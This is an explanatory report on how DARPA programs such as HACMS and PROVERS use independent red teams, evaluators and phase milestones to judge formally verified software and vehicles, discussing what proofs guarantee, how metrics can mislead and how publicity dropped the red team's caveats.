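# Independent evaluation teams and go/no-go milestones in DARPA verification programs, and their use for provable AI safety

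## How a DARPA program is organised and who decides whether work continues

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US defense department, funds high-risk research. The government set it up in 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and spends more than $3 billion a year on it, according to *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (Ranka, 2019), an account by a former DARPA official. The agency pays companies, universities and other outside organisations, which it calls performers, to do the research.

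Some DARPA programs try to prove that software or an autonomous vehicle behaves correctly. In several of them, one group of performers builds the technology and a different group tests it. This division of labour is relevant to research on mathematical guarantees about AI because funders there have the same difficulty, which is that the people who best understand a proof are usually those paid to produce it.

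### What a proof settles

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, the specification for a water tank might be that it must always hold less than 100 litres. Once a second, a controller reads the level and opens the inlet valve for that second if the reading is 90 litres or less. Otherwise it keeps the valve shut. In the engineers' model, the level rises by at most 5 litres in a second when the valve is open and does not rise when it is shut.

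Let *x* be the level now and *x′* the level a second later, and suppose *x* < 100. If *x* ≤ 90, the valve opens and *x′* ≤ 95. If *x* > 90, the valve stays shut and *x′* ≤ *x* < 100. Either way the level stays below 100, and the same argument applies to every later second, so a tank that starts below the limit stays below it. A proof checker, a program that mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof is valid, would accept this.

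The tank may still flood, for example because the specification is wrong. If the tank stands on a slope and spills at 94 litres, the proof uses the wrong limit. The specification also doesn't require the controller to let any water in, so a controller that never opened the valve would satisfy it.

The model may also be wrong. A pressure surge that pushes in 12 litres in one second takes the level from 90 to 102, and rain through an open lid breaks the model's rule about the shut valve. Finally, the system as built may not meet the assumptions of the proof, which treats the controller's reading as the true level. If the sensor reads 6 litres low, the controller sees 90 when the tank holds 96, opens the valve, and the level can reach 101. Rerunning the proof checker would catch none of these problems, so somebody has to ask what the tank is for, measure the pipe and test the sensor.

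The same gaps appear in serious software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the case of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher from outside the CompCert project, stress-tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs across them, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified front end and in the hardware model, both of which the proof assumed to be correct. In the verified middle of the compiler, Regehr's team found none of the faults they had found in every other compiler, and about six CPU-years of testing turned up no case of CompCert producing wrong code.

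Specifications also vary widely in how hard they are to write. Correctness for a compiler can be stated in one sentence: the output must behave as the source program would. Fisher and colleagues think no concise statement is possible for a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. How much has been proved about "verified" software varies widely too. Facebook's Infer tool checks millions of lines of code but proves only the absence of two kinds of fault. The seL4 microkernel has a proof of full functional correctness, which is about 480,000 lines long for 10,000 lines of code. A funder can therefore learn almost nothing from a count of finished proofs until someone has looked at what each one proves.

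### From an idea to a contract

A DARPA program starts with a program manager, who designs it and later recommends what to fund, continue or stop. Each manager works in one of DARPA's six technical offices. The Information Innovation Office, which has run several of the verification programs, returned to an older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office, in May 2026 (DARPA, 2026). According to Ranka, managers typically stay three to five years, while programs typically run for four to six. So the person who judges a program's last phase may well not be the person who set its targets.

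Before proposing a program, a manager will often pay for a "seedling", a quick study to show that the idea has some chance of working. To propose the program itself, the manager has to answer the eight questions of DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, named after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. The first seven cover what the program is trying to do, stated without jargon; how it is done today and the limits of current practice; what is new in the approach; who cares; the risks; the cost; and how long it will take. The eighth is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?", so in principle the manager names the tests before anyone has won a contract. In Ranka's view, a program is not ready to start until all eight questions are answered.

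If the agency's director approves, the manager writes a broad agency announcement, the public document that states the program's goals, structure and metrics and invites proposals. In a guide for its staff, DARPA (2023) lists what managers should consider at this point. This includes whether the program will have several technical areas (numbered parts, each with its own performers), how officials will decide whether to go on from one phase to the next if it has phases, and who will be on the government's team. The guide gives down-selects as an example of how to decide between phases, but leaves the method to the manager.

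Government employees then review the proposals, with at least three reviewers per proposal when DARPA expects to make awards above $2 million. The program manager recommends which proposals to fund. A more senior official, generally the director of the technical office, can approve the recommendations, order a new evaluation, make a different selection or withdraw the program's funding. A contracting officer negotiates and signs the awards, and can later terminate them. According to Ranka, the whole process takes about six months from the director's approval to the first day of technical work.

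DARPA's *Intrinsic Cognitive Security (ICS)* (2023) announced a program to protect people who wear mixed-reality headsets from attacks on their perception and attention. The program has a typical layout, with one technical area that builds and another that evaluates. It runs in two phases of 18 months, each ending in what DARPA calls an assessment and demonstration meeting. DARPA also reserves the right to fund proposals "in phases with options for continued work". An option is further work that the contract already describes and prices, and that the government can take up or decline. CLARA, a program on high-assurance AI, uses options for quite small awards. DARPA (2026) caps each award at $2 million, covering a feasibility study as the base and a proof of concept as the option.

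Contract options make it easier to stop work at the end of a phase, because the government only has to decline to exercise the option. To stop work mid-phase, the contracting officer has to terminate the contract.

### The continued-funding clause

DARPA ties a program's funding to its measured progress through a standard clause, which appears under "Program Metrics" in the Intrinsic Cognitive Security announcement. A program metric is a measure meant to track a program's progress, usually with a target for each phase. DARPA writes that its metrics will serve as "the basis for determining whether satisfactory progress is being made" to justify further funding of the program.

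The clause identifies the evidence for deciding whether work continues, but it does not give a score below which funding stops or name the person who decides. DARPA notes that the detailed targets apply to the entire program and not to each performer. The program could therefore meet its targets while one team contributed very little, and the clause sets no minimum for that team. Proposers must state their own success criteria for each phase, which fills some of the gap, but this means that each team helps set the criteria by which it is judged.

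The metrics can also change during a program. In Intrinsic Cognitive Security, the evaluator's duties include refining them, and Ranka treats such changes as normal because managers learn more about a problem as the work goes on. This seems reasonable, since a target set before the research began may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a target can also shift gradually towards what the teams have already achieved, and an outsider can tell which has happened only if the old target, the new one and the reason for the change are all on record.

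DARPA officials decide whether work continues. Ranka compares the program manager to a chief executive, and the agency director and office director to a board that reviews progress against the original vision, metrics and deliverables. Ranka says this board "will not hesitate to terminate or require course corrections". This is an insider's general description and names no program that the board stopped, so judging how readily DARPA cuts teams requires records of particular cuts. Ranka also reports that only five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users, and that DARPA does not hold the rest against a manager who understood the problem and its risks. That attitude should make bad results easier to report, but the manager who recommends continuing has usually designed the program and picked its performers.

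### Go/no-go milestones and their neighbours

A go/no-go milestone is a test at a set date whose result decides whether funding continues. It requires more of officials than the clause does, because they have to set the test, the pass mark and the consequence in advance. If any of the three is missing, officials still have to discuss what to do when a target is missed.

Several other events in a program's calendar look similar. DARPA's *Precision Inertial Navigation & Positioning On an Integrated Tesseract (PINPOINT)* (2026), an August announcement about navigation sensors rather than verification, includes most of them. Teams meet about every six months and report to the government by teleconference every quarter. In these progress reviews, officials mostly learn what the teams present. In month 12, each team gives a live laboratory demonstration of its sensing components. A demonstration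 shows that something can work at least once, in a setting the team knows well. Ranka recommends demonstrations because they persuade people, and gives the example that people who see a robot climb a wall will believe in wall-climbing robots.

By month 21, each team must deliver at least three packaged sensors to a government laboratory, where DARPA's verification partner checks the results. One of the example tests DARPA lists under "exit criteria" requires a munitions sensor to keep working after repeated shocks of 10,000 times the acceleration of gravity.

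That is close to a go/no-go milestone, but a pass does not guarantee further funding. Selection for the second phase depends on the results, available funds and a new proposal, and DARPA says it has no obligation to hold a second phase at all. The suggested first-phase metric for the same munitions sensor is survival at 1,000 g, a tenth of the level required in the end-of-phase test, so as written a team could meet the metric and still fail the test. DARPA labels both figures illustrative, and the contracts may reconcile them.

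A down-select is a planned reduction in the number of funded teams between phases. It compares teams with one another, whereas a go/no-go milestone compares each team with a fixed standard. The best teams may therefore keep their funding in a down-select even if every team misses the standard, and some teams must leave even if all of them meet it.

One type of PINPOINT award uses payment milestones, where DARPA pays a team a fixed sum for completing an agreed step. A team that misses the step loses that payment, but whether it stays in the program is a separate decision.

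### What makes an evaluator independent

Officials can act on a test result only if they can trust it, and that trust depends largely on the evaluator's independence. Independence has at least three parts, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

An evaluator is organisationally independent if it does not build what it measures. In its Intrinsic Cognitive Security program, DARPA bars any organisation from holding both a building contract and the evaluation contract, even as a subcontractor, although a later passage allows an exception where the two teams are clearly separate. Evaluators can come from outside the government. DARPA encourages its managers to use federally funded research and development centers (laboratories such as Sandia that the US government funds and an outside organisation runs) or similar centers attached to universities.

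Financial independence means that the evaluator takes no money from the builder. When one of these centers joins the government's team, DARPA can pay it through an existing contract, so no builder has to. But DARPA then pays both the evaluator and the builders, and the manager whose program is being tested helps choose them. The evaluator may therefore still have some reason not to embarrass the office that hires it.

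Informational independence means that the evaluator sees what it needs and chooses its own tests. This is probably the easiest part of independence to lose without anyone noticing. In PINPOINT, a team that proposes its own application for the sensor also designs and runs its own end-of-phase laboratory test. The government approves the application, the government and the team agree on the pass mark while negotiating the contract, and the verification partner confirms the result. Even a scrupulous partner with no stake in the sensor could learn only about the conditions the builder had picked. Evaluators had far more freedom in HACMS, a DARPA program to make vehicles resistant to hacking. Fisher and colleagues report that professional attackers began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and were told to break in.

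## HACMS: an attack team tests verified drones and helicopters

DARPA ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal methods could keep hackers out of real vehicles. It paid a red team, hired to attack the vehicles, throughout the program. The red team published its own final report, so anyone can compare its conclusions with DARPA's later public statements.

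### The builders, the attackers and the rules

Kathleen Fisher, the program's first manager and later chief executive of the British research funder ARIA, presented the plan to prospective bidders in February 2012. Her briefing, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), divides the work into five technical areas: operating-system components, control systems, the integration of the two, finished military vehicles, and a red team.

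The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, a not-for-profit engineering company in Massachusetts, held the red team's contract. Its two subcontractors were Oxford University and Assured Information Security (AIS), a company that does penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). According to the team's final report, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), AIS did most of the attacking, while Draper and Oxford developed software for analysing the builders' code mathematically.

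The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the builders' "air team", which included Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and Data61, the Australian laboratory behind the seL4 microkernel. Other performers worked on ground vehicles. DARPA funded both the red team and the builders, and the Air Force Research Laboratory managed both contracts. No builder paid the red team. The same Air Force official, Steven Drager, signed off on Draper's final report and the air team's, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017).

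The air team worked on two aircraft. One was a hobby quadcopter with open-source software, which every researcher in the program could examine. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Among the builders, only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter. Researchers tested their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to the helicopter.

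The rules assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. Fisher and colleagues explain that the program concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once over a wide area. The rules also assumed that the hardware was correct. In the 2012 briefing, DARPA counted an attack as successful if it injected arbitrary code, forced sensors to deliver false values, or, more broadly, prevented users from achieving their mission objectives.

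DARPA planned three 18-month phases. In month 17 of each, the builders would hand working vehicles to the red team, which would report by the end of month 18. In the first phase, the air team delivered its quadcopter in month 16, and the red team had six weeks with it. Fisher and colleagues say the red team assessed whether each vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to trigger a vulnerability. They give no pass mark for either.

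The plan didn't tie the results to funding either. DARPA told bidders that it would not evaluate the teams competitively and did not anticipate a down-select. A team that did badly in an assessment got a list of repairs for the next phase. HACMS had unusually demanding tests but no scheduled cuts, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a team loses its contract for failing a test.

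### The baseline assessment

Before the builders changed anything, the red team used its six weeks of unrestricted access to attack the original vehicles. The attackers took control of the quadcopter in flight, shutting out its legitimate operator. They compromised the helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), a paper by members of the air team. *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, reports that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

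A baseline assessment like this makes later results easier to interpret. When a red team fails to break into a vehicle, the vehicle may be secure or the team may not be very good. The second explanation is much less likely if the same people broke into the original version under the same rules.

In its baseline assessments, Draper found substantial vulnerabilities in every platform and passed its reports to the builders. Some of the vulnerabilities were outside the program's scope, and the builders used the rest to decide what to verify. For example, Boeing added a component to the helicopter to check that commands came from an authorised ground station, a change Rockwell Collins attributes partly to the baseline findings. The red team also did a baseline assessment of a new platform added at the start of the third phase.

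The before-and-after comparison is less informative for the quadcopter than for the helicopter, because the quadcopter had essentially no security to begin with. Fisher and colleagues suspect that its manufacturer cared more about making sure somebody could always control it than about keeping the wrong person out.

A harder problem is that the builders changed many things at once. They replaced old code, added encryption and divided the onboard computers into isolated compartments, and a good engineering team could have done much of this without formal proofs. To find out how much the proofs contributed, DARPA would have needed another team to rebuild the same vehicle by conventional methods on the same budget, which HACMS didn't have. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the combined changes worked, but doesn't show how much formal verification contributed.

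### Phase 1: keeping attackers out

The air team spent the first phase rebuilding the quadcopter's software. Galois designed a programming language called Ivory, which prevents many common memory errors, and used it to rewrite much of the flight control and communications code. By the end of the phase the aircraft, now called the SMACCMCopter, had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code.

The team proved that the software was free of memory errors and that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. It also proved that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually have its effect on the motors. Without that guarantee, a quadcopter that ignored all messages would have counted as secure.

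Cofer and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their requirements. They assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft, so the requirements offer no protection against someone who has stolen an authorised user's identity. They also assumed that an attacker can always jam the radio, so they could not guarantee that messages would reach the aircraft, only how it would treat those it received.

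The red team again had six weeks and all the source code. Its task was to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly, but it failed to break in. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA called the aircraft probably "the most secure UAV on the planet", though DARPA was paying for it.

Fisher and colleagues report that the new software had about 80 percent of the original's ability to follow a route by satellite navigation. The easiest way to make a system harder to attack is to remove features, which is one reason to score function alongside security. Here the loss was small and seems unlikely to explain the change from an easy takeover to no break-in at all.

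### Phase 2: letting the attackers in

For the second phase, the air team made the quadcopter more like a real military aircraft, whose software would be too expensive to rewrite completely. They added a second computer for communications and mission planning. On that computer, seL4 isolated the partition holding the security-critical code from another running Linux and unverified camera software. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way.

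The red team first tried to break in remotely and failed, as before. The program then gave it administrator rights in the Linux partition, so that it could run any code there. The air team demonstrated this arrangement in August 2015, according to *SMACCM*, a project history by Trustworthy Systems, the group that worked on seL4. After six weeks the attackers had not escaped the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. They destroyed the camera software, as expected, and the aircraft kept flying under its operator's control.

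This tested the proofs better than the first phase had. If attackers never get into a system, nobody learns whether its partitions would have contained them. Because the program gave the red team a foothold inside the system, the team could spend its six weeks testing the property that seL4's developers had proved, which is that code in one partition cannot interfere with code in another.

In the function test, Boeing flew the helicopter with the new software on 24 July 2015, about 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (May 2016) reported that the red team had not yet broken into anything HACMS had developed.

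### Phase 3: insiders and demonstrations

In the last phase, the air team extended the work to the helicopter's flight-control computer and added geofences to both aircraft. A geofence is software that stops a vehicle from leaving a defined area, regardless of commands from its other software.

The program also loosened its rule about physical access. In the final helicopter demonstration, on 9 February 2017, one attack began with a compromised maintenance device and the other with a camera that arrived with malicious software already on it. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the red team wrote the virus for the maintenance attack. Neither attack drove the helicopter out of its permitted zone.

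Two months later, in Virginia, the air team flew two versions of the quadcopter under the same attack. The attackers took control of the one with a security hole, while the one running the verified software completed its mission. Both events were demonstrations, and the organisers knew beforehand what the attack would be and roughly how it would end. The events therefore illustrate well what isolation does but add little to the evidence from the six-week assessments.

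Only part of the helicopter's software was verified. The camera software and data recorder remained mostly old code running in Linux partitions, and the flight-control computer kept an unverified commercial operating system. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. These gaps follow from the program's approach of verifying the parts that protect everything else, which made the aircraft's security depend heavily on whether the boundaries between those parts and the rest were drawn correctly.

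### What the red team concluded

Draper reports that the final vehicles resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. The builders' tools and proofs were supposed to exclude these kinds of fault, so the methods did very well at what they were designed to do.

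Draper also found remaining vulnerabilities, which it sorts into three categories. The first is specification weaknesses, where the builders' formal requirements did not match what people wanted. The red team got one air platform to violate its geofence, and it found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the software had a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down.

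A simple calculation shows how the braking failure can happen. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and decelerating at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle travels at 6 metres per second and its designers believe it can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared. They calculate a stopping distance of 3 metres and prove that the software always starts braking at least that far from an obstacle. If the real vehicle manages only half that deceleration, it needs 6 metres to stop. When it starts braking 3 metres away, it will hit the obstacle at more than 4 metres per second, even though the proof is still valid. Draper classifies this as a specification problem, though it could equally count as a wrong model, one of the gaps that a proof leaves open.

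Draper does not identify the aircraft that broke its geofence or explain how it did so. But Rockwell Collins describes the helicopter's geofence as a simple two-dimensional rectangle, which shows how a formal requirement can be narrower than the intention behind it. A commander who wants to keep an aircraft out of a piece of airspace probably cares about altitude, which a two-dimensional rectangle does not limit.

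The second category is communications. Many aspects of communications security were ruled out of scope early in the program, and Draper calls the resulting vulnerabilities unsurprising. For nearly every critical communications weakness in the original vehicles, Draper found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the final ones. It says the HACMS tools are not at fault, because their makers never claimed to offer proven cryptographic protection.

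This finding depends on the baseline assessment, and it partly makes up for the lack of a comparison team, because communications worked a little like a control group. The same people rebuilt the same vehicles over the same years, and communications, which the program mostly left out, stayed about as weak as before. This suggests that the gains elsewhere did not come simply from newer code or from the builders becoming more careful in general. It still doesn't separate the effect of proofs from the effect of attention, because the builders gave communications less of both.

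Draper's third category is misuse of the tools. Non-experts can't always tell what a tool has verified, so they may overestimate their guarantees. For example, a geofence written in Ivory is free of a whole class of memory errors, but Ivory does not check that the fence is in the right place or that the code enforces it. Someone who hears that the geofence is written in "a high-assurance language" could easily assume that it does.

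### "Yet to be successfully hacked"

In August 2021, four years after the program ended, DARPA opened the quadcopter to outsiders at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Air Force Magazine, this was the first time the agency had invited anyone who wanted to try to hack it. Attackers could do what they liked inside the camera software. The challenge was to get from there to the aircraft's command and control, and nobody succeeded.

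The event brought in people who had never met with the builders, but it was otherwise a weaker test than those in Phase 2. Convention visitors have hours or days, not six weeks, and may have little reason to try hard. Organisers had also disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, partly to comply with safety rules, so a flaw like the geofence violation would have been hard to notice. The result is further evidence that the partition holds, but it provides little evidence about the weaknesses that Draper had reported.

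The publicity omitted these distinctions. The magazine called the software "unhackable". A message on the seL4 mailing list, signed Gernot (2021), said the kernel's verified security had "predictably" and "comprehensively" defeated the hackers.

DARPA's case study, which mentions the DEF CON event, says of the Little Bird: "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." It also says that red-team exercises exposed weaknesses the builders could fix before deployment, but it doesn't mention that any remained at the end.

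DARPA's statement is largely compatible with Draper's report. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw in a system, from an exploit, an attack that uses flaws to gain unauthorised access. A helicopter can have vulnerabilities that nobody has yet exploited. DARPA's statement is also about an aircraft, so the ground vehicle that crashed into obstacles does not contradict it. If "hacked" means breaking out of the camera partition and taking over the flight controls, Draper's finding of no isolation failures directly supports DARPA's statement.

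In 2012, DARPA told bidders that an attack would count as successful if it prevented users from achieving their mission objectives. Pushing an aircraft across a boundary it was supposed to respect could well do that, so the accounts are harder to reconcile if "hacked" has this meaning. The same difficulty applies to Fisher's statement in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team was unable to disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any test after the baseline.

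Cofer and colleagues make the more careful claim that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered portions of either aircraft. Draper reports critical communications vulnerabilities in the "newly implemented" final vehicles. Both could be true if those vulnerabilities were in the ground vehicles, were in parts of the aircraft that the air team had not re-engineered, or could not be exploited in practice. Draper's public report does not give enough detail to tell.

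Some later accounts of the findings left out Draper's caveats. Draper wrote that the vehicles resisted most forms of attack. Rockwell Collins kept that qualification in its own final report, writing that its methods can produce systems that resist "most cyber-attacks". Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's praise, including the word "most", but not the next paragraph of Draper's report, which discusses the problems that remain. DARPA's later case study omits the qualification.

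The case study also dramatises the flight test when it says that DARPA's team was so confident in the software that it was willing to risk the lives of the two pilots on board. Rockwell Collins explains that a safety pilot can disable and override the helicopter's autonomous system, which keeps the flight safe whatever the engineers change in the mission software. There was presumably some risk, as in any test flight, but the pilots were there to take over if the software failed.

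DARPA's sentence is probably true in the narrow sense but misleading as a summary of the program. Anyone thinking of buying such a vehicle would want to know that communications security had been largely out of scope, and the case study doesn't mention it. The agency could still have reported an impressive result by writing that no attacker is known to have escaped from the isolated camera software, and that other weaknesses remained.

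### How independent was the red team?

The red team did not build the vehicles and had access to everything it needed, but it worked closely with the builders, as DARPA had intended. In the 2012 briefing, DARPA asked for "strong interaction between all participants" and told the red team to work with the other performers on potential flaws throughout the program. Cofer and colleagues call the red team "friendly adversaries", and Fisher says the attackers took part in design meetings.

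Six weeks is a short time to understand a helicopter, so it helps if the testers have already followed its design. They can start with the places where they suspect the engineers cut corners. AIS's method relies on such guesses. Its testers build their own reference model of a system and ask where limited time or money might have forced a compromise. Letting testers follow the design also matches the program's assumption that the attacker knows everything.

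Early contact also makes faults easier to fix. While preparing to analyse an early version of the quadcopter's communications code, a red team member noticed that it was open to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. Draper says the end-of-phase assessments and its regular collaboration with the builders helped remove many more vulnerabilities before the final delivery. Builders also had less reason to hide problems, because a bad result did not threaten their funding.

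The argument against this arrangement is that the attack team had helped improve the designs it evaluated at the end. By the third phase, the builders had spent years learning how this team attacked and had fixed the flaws it found. If the same team then finds no flaws, that is weaker evidence of how the vehicles would fare against unfamiliar attackers. Evaluators who attend design meetings may also adopt the designers' assumptions, and they may find it awkward to reject a design they helped improve.

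Judging by its report, Draper does not seem to have become lenient. It praised the builders warmly, but it also published findings that its customer later left out of the publicity. The worry about familiarity is harder to dismiss, because even an honest team will miss attacks that none of its members think of. DARPA could have kept the original red team for the whole program and added a second one for the final assessment, with the same source code and six weeks. DEF CON brought in outsiders but did not give them that access or time.

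Draper and Oxford also developed analysis tools, and an evaluator with its own research to advance has some reason to choose targets that suit its tools. Draper's formal analysis concentrated on code that Galois had written in Ivory and its companion language, Tower, partly because both compile to C, which Draper's tools could already read. Draper made this choice on the advice of the DARPA program manager. The advice was sensible and concerned the formal analysis, not the penetration tests, but it meant that the official responsible for the program's success helped decide which code the evaluators would examine most rigorously.

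Almost everything the public knows about the vehicles' security comes from the penetration tests, and the tools contributed little to the verdict. Draper used the tools to prove that a small light-blinking program behaved correctly, and to show that they could detect the replay attack a person had already found. Draper also used them to confirm that Tower's design rules out some common concurrency errors, for settings taken from a few example programs. Fracture, the decompiler that the project was named after, reached a prototype in 2014, and Draper then stopped improving it.

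Draper's public report spends about a page on the results of those tests. It cites a separate series of Vehicle Security Assessment Reports for the details but does not reproduce them. An outsider therefore can't count the vulnerabilities that remained, see how serious each one was, or check who ruled which problems out of scope and why. Some secrecy is reasonable when one of the vehicles is a military helicopter, and DARPA had warned bidders at the 2012 briefing that details of vulnerabilities might be classified. But without helping attackers, DARPA could have released a table of how many vulnerabilities the red team found in each phase, how severe they were and how many the builders fixed.

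## PROVERS: measuring whether ordinary engineers can keep proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. When an engineer edits the code, the proof may stop working even if the new code is correct, and somebody has to repair it. In HACMS, specialists wrote and maintained the proofs. The US military has far more software than specialists could keep up with, so a method that needs them for every update will only be used on a few systems.

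In March 2023, DARPA announced a program to reduce that dependence, called Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS). Its program manager, William Martin, wanted ordinary developers to be able to use formal methods with little disruption to how they already work, according to DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023). Martin had also run PEARLS, a smaller project on using machine learning to generate and maintain proofs.

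PROVERS lasts 42 months. *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)*, a summary of the broad agency announcement on the contracts site HigherGov, lists phases of 12, 18 and 12 months, with tasks of low, medium and then high complexity. DARPA expected to start in late autumn 2023. If it did, and kept to schedule, the last phase began around the middle of 2026 and should end in mid-2027.

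### Who builds, who attacks and who keeps the evidence

DARPA explained most of the program's measurement plan in its answers to 63 questions from bidders, *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023). The program has three technical areas. Performers in the first build proof tools, fit them into a normal development process and record how people use them. Performers in the second supply a platform, or "system under test", for trying the tools. The third is a red team.

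DARPA assigned a fourth group, Sandia National Laboratories, to work outside the numbered areas on what the agency calls quantitative evaluation and evidence curation. Sandia collects the test systems, tools, proofs and assessment results, and evaluates the work at the end of each phase. It had done similar work for CASE, an earlier DARPA program on cyber-resilient systems. *Assessment Foundations for DARPA's CASE* (Sutton, 2018) presented Sandia's thinking on assessment for that program. A subsidiary of the engineering company Honeywell manages Sandia for the US Department of Energy.

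Sandia, the lead laboratory on the evaluation team, is "ineligible as a performer at any level", so it cannot take a main contract or a subcontract. Other federally funded research and development centers may bid for the technical areas. Sandia was in place before DARPA had chosen any performers, so no performer could pick its own evaluator.

The exclusion rule covers only awards under this announcement, not a laboratory's earlier work. Sandia had developed a satellite communications board in a seedling study for PROVERS, according to the documentation for Galois' *VERSE-OpenSUT*, a PROVERS test system. Galois listed the board as a possible source for an optional part of its system. The released version doesn't include that part, so Sandia did not end up evaluating a system that contained its own work, but the exclusion rule alone would not have prevented such an evaluation.

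DARPA expected each red team assessment in PROVERS to take two to four weeks, depending on the system, whereas the HACMS red team had six. DARPA told bidders to plan for three systems. In the first two phases, the red team tests each system before the builders improve it. It also tests each system at the end of every phase. It gets the platform team's digital files and expertise, and any hardware or simulator that team makes available.

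One bidder asked whether the red team would also look at the requirements that the teams were verifying. DARPA answered that the red team would concentrate on the security of the system. That is a pity, because some of the HACMS red team's most useful findings concerned weak requirements. In its answers, DARPA doesn't assign the review of requirements to Sandia either.

### Counting property classes

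PROVERS has several metrics, but in the FAQ DARPA doesn't give a pass mark for any of them or say what happens to a team that misses a target.

One metric is the number of classes of system properties that a team proves in each phase. DARPA describes a class as a group of related properties and gives correctness, information flow and isolation as examples. Each team proposes its own classes, because the properties depend on the system. DARPA wants tools that can handle many kinds of property, and it prefers rich properties to simple ones that existing tools can already check at scale.

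Galois leads one of the teams, and its choice of classes shows how much latitude teams have. Galois' *VERSE* describes CN, a language in which a programmer writes specifications next to ordinary C code. The team's ten classes include "linear arithmetic constraints", "loop invariants" (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats) and "properties involving function pointers". These are kinds of statement that CN can express, whereas DARPA's examples are kinds of assurance that a user might want. A team could therefore prove statements in five of Galois' classes and still provide only one of DARPA's kinds of assurance, correctness.

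The contracts are also spread unevenly across the ten classes, which the totals don't show. Galois reports 181 contracts, where a contract is the set of specifications attached to one function. Of these, 170 involve simple ownership properties, which concern the memory that a piece of code may use. Seven classes have at least one contract, but two of them have only two each. A score of seven out of ten counts all seven classes equally.

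Galois also publishes a more informative figure than these. It has tied 51 of the system's 84 written requirements to particular contracts, and readers can look up the 33 that no contract covers. The documentation also states other limits. Galois did not verify the autopilot, which is outside code, and it makes no security claims about unverified components. Its guarantees also rely on Linux and other software underneath the verified parts.

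### Counting red-team findings and friction

Another metric, according to HigherGov's summary, is the percentage of the red team's serious findings that remain after evaluation. This at least starts from a baseline assessment, but the percentage depends heavily on how bad the system was to begin with. If the red team finds 20 serious flaws in a careless design and the builders fix 18, the score is 10 percent. If it finds two in a careful design and the builders fix one, the score is 50 percent, even though the second system is probably safer.

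New flaws also make the percentage ambiguous. If the red team returns to the first system and finds the two old flaws and three new ones, the builders might report 10 percent remaining or 25 percent, depending on whether they count the new ones. Publishing the counts themselves would avoid the problem.

DARPA left most of the design of the usability evaluation to Sandia, working with the program manager. The FAQ gives "friction" as an example, meaning the effort a programmer needs to adopt a technique and keep using it. Sandia, which has a laboratory that studies how people interact with machines, advises on the minimum data to collect. The toolmakers build data collection into their tools, the platform teams generate the data by using them, and Sandia evaluates the results.

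### Proof maintenance and the Amazon example

The metric closest to the program's purpose is the percentage of proof lines that need manual changes after a software update. DARPA wants this percentage to be low because manual repair takes up the time of scarce experts.

DARPA cited s2n as grounds for optimism. s2n is Amazon's open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and Amazon reruns the proofs about it whenever the code changes. According to DARPA, 953 of 956 code changes over one year led to automatic corrections in the proofs, and Amazon needed proof engineers for the other three.

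That is an impressive 99.7 percent, but it is a percentage of changes, while the PROVERS metric is a percentage of proof lines. DARPA also doesn't say how many of the 956 changes touched code that the proofs cover. If a programmer corrects a comment or edits an unverified part of s2n, the proofs still hold without help from sophisticated tools.

An invented example shows how the two measures relate. Suppose a proof has 10,000 lines and the software goes through 956 changes. For 953 of them nobody has to touch the proof. For each of the other three, an engineer has to rewrite 500 lines by hand. The maintenance score after a change is

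*manual share = lines changed by hand ÷ total lines of proof*

so it is 0 percent for each of the 953 easy changes and 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5 percent, for each of the three hard ones.

For PROVERS, DARPA planned about two changes per system in the first phase, four in the second and two in the third, far fewer than 956. With the same tool, proof and software, a team scores 0 percent if it submits two of the easy changes and 5 percent if it submits two of the hard ones.

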